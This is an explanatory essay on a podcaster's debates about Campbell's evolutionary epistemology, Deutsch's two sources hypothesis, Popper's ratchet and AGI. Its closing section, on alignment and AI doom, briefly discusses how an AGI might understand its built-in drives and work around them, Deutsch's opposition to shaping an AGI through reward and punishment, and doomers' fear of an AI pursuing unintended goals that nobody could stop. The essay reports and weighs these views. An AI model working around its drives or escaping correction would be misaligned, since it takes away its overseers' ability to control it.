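Masrani is harsher about the five steps. He compares them to a genre of papers that present jumping frogs or orchestras playing as new optimisation methods. He says "Start with a problem" is good advice for a person, but nobody can program it in Python. He argues that if an implementation of the procedure wouldn't differ from the algorithms it is supposed to generalise, the procedure is a metaphor.

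To show how loosely it fits, he rewrites naive Bayes in the same five steps. Given an image of a digit, the classifier scores each possible answer from 0 to 9 and keeps the one with the highest score. Described this way, naive Bayes also varies and selects, although Nielson and Elton had offered it as an exception.

This works for the finished classifier, but not for its training. A simple naive Bayes program learns by counting, for example, how often a given pixel is dark in images of a 7, without comparing rival solutions. If the knowledge comes from training, naive Bayes is still the same kind of counterexample as the direct formula.

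Masrani's last objection is that the argument is circular. Nielson and Elton define "knowledge-creation" as the improvement of variants through this process, so algorithms that use the process create knowledge by definition. The definition also undermines their search for counterexamples, because nothing could create knowledge any other way. They need a separate test of success, such as Campbell's, which was an increase in the fit between a system and its environment. By that standard, w = 2 is an improvement on w = 0 however the program found it.

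### The replies

In a reply updated in September 2023, Nielson said Masrani had mistaken the paper's purpose. He had wanted to introduce computer scientists to Campbell, and the question about Popper and machine learning was a teaser he considered the least interesting part. He said the five steps were a "steel manned" version of Campbell's theory, the strongest he could construct, and he believed he was refuting it. He had called it "our proposed version" because scholars disagree about what Campbell meant by "blind".

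He also had a fair answer to the joke about Python. Nobody can program "the class of search algorithms" either, but computer scientists still find it useful to discuss what its members have in common. A classification doesn't have to be a new algorithm, but it does have to exclude something, which is why the counterexamples matter so much.

Nielson's account fits the part of the paper where he and Elton look for exceptions, but not the abstract, where they argue that the framework "provides a better foundation for understanding AI systems", or the conclusion, where they recommend it again. A framework can be useful without being universal, so these parts don't strictly contradict each other. But a reader would be unlikely to guess from the abstract that Nielson thought the theory was wrong, and Masrani's reading was natural.

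Elton conceded much more, agreeing "100%" with the criticisms. He said the paper had been rushed and its framework was too "meta" to yield anything interesting yet. He still hoped it would lead to a theory of intelligent agents that combined Popper and Bayes, as an alternative to treating all such agents as approximations of AIXI. That aim may partly explain why the abstract differs from Nielson's reply, although Elton said that Nielson had written most of the paper.

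Both men promised a revision. None seems to have appeared, but Nielson kept working on the subject in the podcast. In the August episode *Campbell's Evolutionary Epistemology* (2025), he summarised two of Campbell's less accessible papers. He now used Campbell's name for the theory, as he had told Masrani he would, and described it as covering a class of algorithms. That December, Nielson and Johansen (2025) asked in *Campbell vs Deutsch* whether Campbell's and Deutsch's ideas could be reconciled. In the next episode, Nielson examined whether Popper's guesses and refutations are the same process as Campbell's variation and selection, as he and Elton had assumed in 2021.

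## Disagreements with Deutsch, and views on AGI and its risks

Nielson defends Deutsch's claims that AGI is possible and that people are universal explainers. They disagree mainly about what counts as knowledge, which also affects how they would judge a machine. Deutsch claims that only biological evolution and human minds create knowledge. Nielson calls this the two sources hypothesis and examined it in six weekly episodes from January to March 2024.

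### The two sources hypothesis

Deutsch defines knowledge as adapted information that causes itself to persist. A gene that helps build a good eye helps its carriers survive, and their offspring inherit it. A good bridge design lasts because the bridges stand and engineers copy it. Molnar (2021), in *The Replicator Theory of Knowledge*, develops a theory from Deutsch's writings in which knowledge doesn't have to be justified or true. On this view, a bacterium contains a great deal of knowledge, and so does Newton's theory of gravity, even though it is false.

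The hypothesis is more plausible than it first sounds. Many other things that seem to create knowledge usually owe their success to an earlier source. A chess program plays well because programmers worked out how to search for good moves, and a dog can learn tricks because evolution produced its ability to learn. Human explanations also reach much further than an antibody or a trick. For example, they could help people divert an asteroid. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* adds that the ability to create knowledge arose in one jump, when a change, perhaps a small one, made our ancestors' minds universal. If so, there are no halfway cases, and AlphaGo, the program that beat Go champion Lee Sedol, creates no knowledge even about Go.

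In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch discusses a robot that learns to walk by artificial evolution. A programmer writes a simple control program for its legs. A computer makes copies with random changes, tests them and keeps those that make the robot walk best. After many rounds, the robot may walk well using a program nobody wrote. Deutsch suspects that the programmer supplied the knowledge anyway, by choosing useful basic instructions and a sensible way to score the attempts. He suggests starting from random instructions to see whether the robot would improve without that help.

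Nielson began his series with this robot in *Episode 75*, where he pointed out an apparent contradiction. The evolved program is adapted information that causes itself to remain so, because the computer keeps the versions that make the robot walk well. It therefore meets Deutsch's definition of knowledge, yet Deutsch doesn't count it.

Genes need a suitable environment to survive and bridge designs need engineers, so the program isn't unusual in needing a person to set up a computer to copy it. Tracing the knowledge back to the programmer requires a principled reason to stop there. Evolution produced the programmer's brain, so without such a reason evolution would get the credit for every human idea and be the only source of knowledge. Deutsch would presumably stop at people because they are universal. Universality does distinguish a programmer from a robot, but the definition of knowledge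 doesn't mention it.

Nielson had already debated a similar question of credit while discussing Campbell's theory of variation and selection. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog reply to Nielson, discusses Campbell's remarks on Logic Theorist, an early program that searched for proofs by keeping any step that brought a formula closer to the desired result. Nielson thought Campbell would call this search "blind" because the rule of thumb might be wrong. The reply argues that the rule contains knowledge somebody already had, and that only the trial and error left after applying it is blind. Either reading helps Nielson against Deutsch, because Campbell held that knowledge built into the search can't explain a new solution. So the programmer's choices may shorten the robot's search without containing the walk it finds.

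Deutsch and the physicist Chiara Marletto have a more exact definition of knowledge from constructor theory, their attempt to restate physics in terms of which transformations are possible. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, as a catalyst does. They define knowledge as information that can act as a constructor and keep itself in existence. In *Episode 76*, a week after his first episode on the robot, Nielson asked whether this definition would exclude the robot. By the end of the series, he seems to have decided that it would do so only with extra criteria that Deutsch leaves implicit.

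*Episode 77* covers other possible counterexamples, including the immune system, machine learning and trade secrets. People create trade secrets, but these may still be a counterexample because a company preserves them by preventing copies, while genes and popular ideas survive by spreading. Nielson also asked whether the knowledge that could take people to the moon is physically different from other knowledge, or whether human minds just search more broadly and deeply.

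Animals are probably the hardest case for Deutsch. He claims that they create no knowledge because all their knowledge is in their genes, but he also accepts that they have memes, which are behaviours they copy from one another and are by definition outside the genome. Nielson devoted *Episode 78* to this problem. Deutsch can answer that genes provide the ability to copy, but some animal still had to discover the behaviour first.

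Two years earlier, Nielson had made four episodes about Richard Byrne, a researcher on animal intelligence whose work Deutsch also uses. According to My Podcast Data, Deutsch emphasises that great apes copy individual gestures without understanding what each one does, while Byrne emphasises how flexibly the apes combine actions to reach a new goal, and believes they can think. Nielson called Byrne's methods "awesomely Popperian" and discussed many examples of behaviour that he thought neither genetic programming nor trial and error could explain.

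In episode 44, in May 2022, Nielson reported a private conversation in which he had asked Deutsch whether he disagreed with Popper and Campbell about what knowledge is. The published notes omit Deutsch's answers. Two years later, Nielson still treated the robot and the immune system as outside Deutsch's category, and he described them with Deutsch's phrase "a simulacrum of knowledge".

That phrase is the origin of "simul-knowledge", a separate category that Nielson proposed in *Episode 80*. The proposal would let Deutsch keep the word "knowledge" for the products of his two sources and give the other examples their own theory. Nielson found this theory very easy to write, because it is the constructor theory of knowledge with nothing added.

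The proposal is awkward for Deutsch because genes and human ideas meet the same definition, so they would be simul-knowledge too, with some further property that makes them knowledge. A defender of the two sources hypothesis then has to name that property. If it is "coming from evolution or a human mind", the hypothesis is true by definition. If it is explaining something, genes don't have it.

### Popper's ratchet

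In April 2024, a month after the series ended, Nielson set out Popper's ratchet, the rule he would use to judge a defence like this. Under this rule, you may fix a problem in a scientific theory only by making the theory more empirical, so that observation has more chances to refute it.

The idea goes back to Popper's youth in Vienna. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was struck by Einstein's critical spirit and by its total absence in Marx, Freud and Adler. Einstein had predicted how much the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers' measurements could have proved him wrong. Popper thought that Adler's followers could explain any behaviour, or its opposite, as a response to feelings of inferiority.

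An example from the philosopher Alan Chalmers shows how the ratchet works. Suppose the theory is that bread nourishes people, and then a batch of bread in a French village makes people seriously ill. A defender could say that all bread except that batch nourishes people, but the ratchet forbids this repair because it drops the failed prediction and adds no new ones. The ratchet would allow the defender to say that bread nourishes people unless a certain fungus grew on the grain, because this version makes new predictions that could fail. Investigators might find no fungus in the flour, or might feed infected grain to animals and see no harm.

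Even the permitted repair removes one possible refutation, since a poisonous loaf containing the fungus no longer counts against the theory. Calling a theory "more testable" therefore requires some judgement about which tests matter, and Nielson's critics could dispute that judgement.

Two weeks later, in *Episode 83*, Nielson made the ratchet part of a general account of Popper. He thinks Popper added a "second axis" to ordinary reasoning by telling people to choose bold, risky theories with as much empirical content as possible. More content makes a theory less probable. For example, "it will rain and be windy tomorrow" has more content than "it will rain tomorrow", but it can't be more probable, since P(a ∧ b) ≤ P(a) for any two statements. Someone who only wanted to avoid being wrong would therefore prefer vague theories. Nielson says that without the second axis, critical rationalism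 collapses back into ordinary reasoning.

He thinks many CritRats have missed this. Critical rationalists usually recommend acting on the best available theory, the one that has survived criticism better than its rivals. In episode 92, Nielson described a "Crit Rat Loophole" that lets people call any theory they like the best one after very little criticism. He partly blames Popper, who applied his method to philosophical theories in a chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations* but, in Nielson's view, didn't explain how to tell a good philosophical explanation from a bad one. The chapter includes Popper's case against determinism, which Nielson thinks fails.

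His remedy, in episode 93, was to extend the ratchet to philosophy through "checkability", a broader version of testability. He called the opposite practice "vague-manning", which he described as "worse than dogmatism". That judgment is harsh but makes sense for a Popperian, because a dogmatist who insists on a definite claim at least gives others something to refute.

In the argument over genes and intelligence, some of Deutsch's fans say that genes have no influence on universal explainers. Nielson replied in 2022 that Deutsch never said this, and that defenders of universality must not ignore repeatable observations or explain them away. Brett Hall thinks everyone has the same capacity to learn, and says that people differ only in how interested they are in what society values.

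If an experiment found that some people learn faster than others, Hall could say that the slower learners were less interested. The ratchet permits this answer only if researchers can measure interest separately, perhaps by what people choose to do in their free time, rather than infer it from the slow learning alone. Nielson asked in 2023 whether such an experiment would refute universality itself or only Hall's interpretation of it. He and Johansen also said how much they liked Hall's theory.

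Nielson applies similar reasoning to opponents of Popper. In episode 128 he discussed his long exchange with Kieren, a philosopher who argues that critical rationalism implicitly depends on induction. Nielson answered that Kieren had removed so much content from the idea of induction that nothing could count against it. He then asked whether critical rationalists protect their own favourite theories in the same way.

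### Deutsch against Popper

In episode 138, from 2026, Nielson attributed some of the CritRats' drift away from Popper to Deutsch himself. Nielson and Johansen list the points of divergence as verisimilitude, demarcation, testability versus criticism, and the meaning of "refutation".

Popper's demarcation separates empirical theories from all others. He wrote his rules mainly for empirical theories, while Deutsch extends them to the criticism of any idea. This allows a Deutschian to reject a bad moral theory, or the fairies, without an experiment. If Nielson is right about the loophole, it also makes criticism too easy, because a clever person can object to almost anything, whereas a failed prediction is hard to argue away. But Popper had already begun to extend his method in the chapter Nielson objects to, so this difference from Deutsch is partly one of degree.

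Popper tried to define verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth, by comparing theories' true and false consequences. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed that, under his definition, one false theory could never be closer to the truth than another. That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks science progresses from one false theory to a better one. Nielson accepts that Deutsch was trying to solve real problems in Popper's work, and thinks Deutsch's changes bring both improvements and new difficulties.

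Their dispute over probability is about whether chance exists. In the many-worlds version of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some universe, so Deutsch says that nothing is random and that probability is only a "flat-earth approximation", useful in practice but false about the world. After an exchange with Deutsch on Twitter, Nielson discussed the claim in episode 129 and worked through the mathematics of Deutsch's lecture "Physics Without Probability" in episode 134. He concluded that the argument doesn't add up, and that Deutsch's own reasoning seems to imply that probability is nothing like a flat-earth approximation. One reason to share his doubt is that a flat map becomes measurably wrong over long distances, while under Deutsch's theory people should bet on quantum experiments exactly as if the usual probabilities were real. Nielson suspected the disagreement might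 be only about words, and he asked anyone who understood Deutsch's argument to show him his mistake.

### From AlphaGo to language models

In June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Nielson thought that existing AI was not a path to AGI. According to the notes to episode 24, the media confuse the two because AGI gets the attention while only ordinary AI is advancing. He still found AI exciting, because it connects with all four of Deutsch's strands.

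By that November he was giving existing programs more credit. AlphaGo had found a style of play that was new to humans and surprised its programmers, which IBM's chess program Deep Blue had never done. Nielson said that AlphaGo had no understanding or explanatory knowledge, so it wasn't creative in the way a universal explainer is, but that it had gone beyond what its programmers knew. He thought this challenged the "Pseudo-Deutsch Theory of Knowledge", his name for the version of Deutsch's views popular among fans, and fitted Campbell's views well.

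In September 2022, after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the language model LaMDA was sentient, Nielson discussed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. Some of Deutsch's fans dismiss the test, and Nielson thought their reasons made no sense. He proposed a more formal "Turing Test 2.0" that removes the deception, and asked whether a chatbot would ever pass it.

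He returned to "Creative Blocks" in a May 2023 episode. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong post about the essay, rejects Deutsch's claim that the field had made no progress, arguing that some kinds of neural network and other probabilistic models were an important advance. The episode's notes describe AI as more exciting than ever but leave open whether it was any closer to "true universal intelligence". That November, episode 70 covered a Microsoft paper claiming that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, along with criticisms by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The notes include the question of how ChatGPT is related to AGI, but not Nielson's answer.

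In episode 108 (May 2025), the hosts and Dan Gish discussed a popular CritRat argument that language models are the opposite of human intelligence because the models obey and people can disobey. They also asked whether it "really, truly" makes sense to deny that the work of OpenAI or DeepMind is at least an important stepping stone to human-level creativity. The wording suggests some impatience with the denial but doesn't commit Nielson to the opposite view.

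Six months later, in an episode on beliefs, he criticised the "disobedience criteria" directly while discussing the value and dangers of mythic belief systems. One weakness of the criterion is that companies train language models to follow instructions, so their obedience may reveal more about the training than about what the models could do. Disobedience is also too easy to achieve, since a faulty printer also fails to follow instructions.

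A recent mathematical proof is a harder test of the two sources hypothesis than AlphaGo was. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), an AI research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in the theory of quantum computing, on the third day of a run. A defender of Deutsch could say that people posed the problem, wrote the mathematics the system learned from, and built the proof checker that defines success. The defender could add that searching for a proof a computer can check is closer to ordinary programming than to explaining dark matter. Someone on Nielson's side could say that no person or gene contained this proof beforehand, and that mathematicians will preserve it because it works, so it meets Deutsch's definition of knowledge at least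 as well as the robot's walk. The defender has a good reason to deny that the system is an AGI, but a weaker one to deny that it created knowledge, because a human who found the same proof with the same textbooks and checker would be credited with creating knowledge.

### Alignment and AI doom

In 2022, Tracy asked why universal explainers can have untreatable personality disorders and whether this mattered for AGI safety. Nielson took up the safety question in August, in episode 49. He started with Elon Musk's warning that AI research is like "summoning the demon" and needs regulation.

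The episode compares AI alignment, the attempt to make an AI's goals fit people's interests, with the way genes steer people. Genes reward and punish people through pleasure and pain, and also influence what people notice. Nielson asked what would stop people from doing the same to an AGI if genes can do it to a universal explainer, and whether people should do so even if they could.

The analogy is a useful reply to the claim that universality rules out built-in drives, but it is less reassuring as a plan for safety. Evolution made sex rewarding because it reliably led to children, and then people invented contraception. A universal explainer can understand its drives and work around them, so the analogy suggests that engineers could influence an AGI but not control it. Evolution also had many generations to correct its failures, which engineers may not have.

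Deutsch answers the moral question more clearly. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) opposes using rewards and punishments to shape an AGI's thoughts. He regards an AGI as a person and wants it to be free to conjecture. The editor of the book containing the essay remarked that several other contributors would consider this dangerous. Nielson's question is compatible with either view, and the notes don't show which he prefers.

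Nielson and Johansen came back to the risks in episode 139, "The Rational Doomers". They asked why so many people who pride themselves on being rational believe that AI will soon cause an apocalypse, and what assumptions that belief rests on. They clearly regard the belief as pessimistic, but the notes contain no argument against it.

Many doomers argue that an AI much more capable than people could pursue goals its makers never intended, and that nobody would be able to stop it. Deutsch's theory suggests that people, as universal explainers, can come to understand anything an AI understands, and so can correct its errors. But that reply is about what people could understand eventually, and doomers worry that people won't have enough time.
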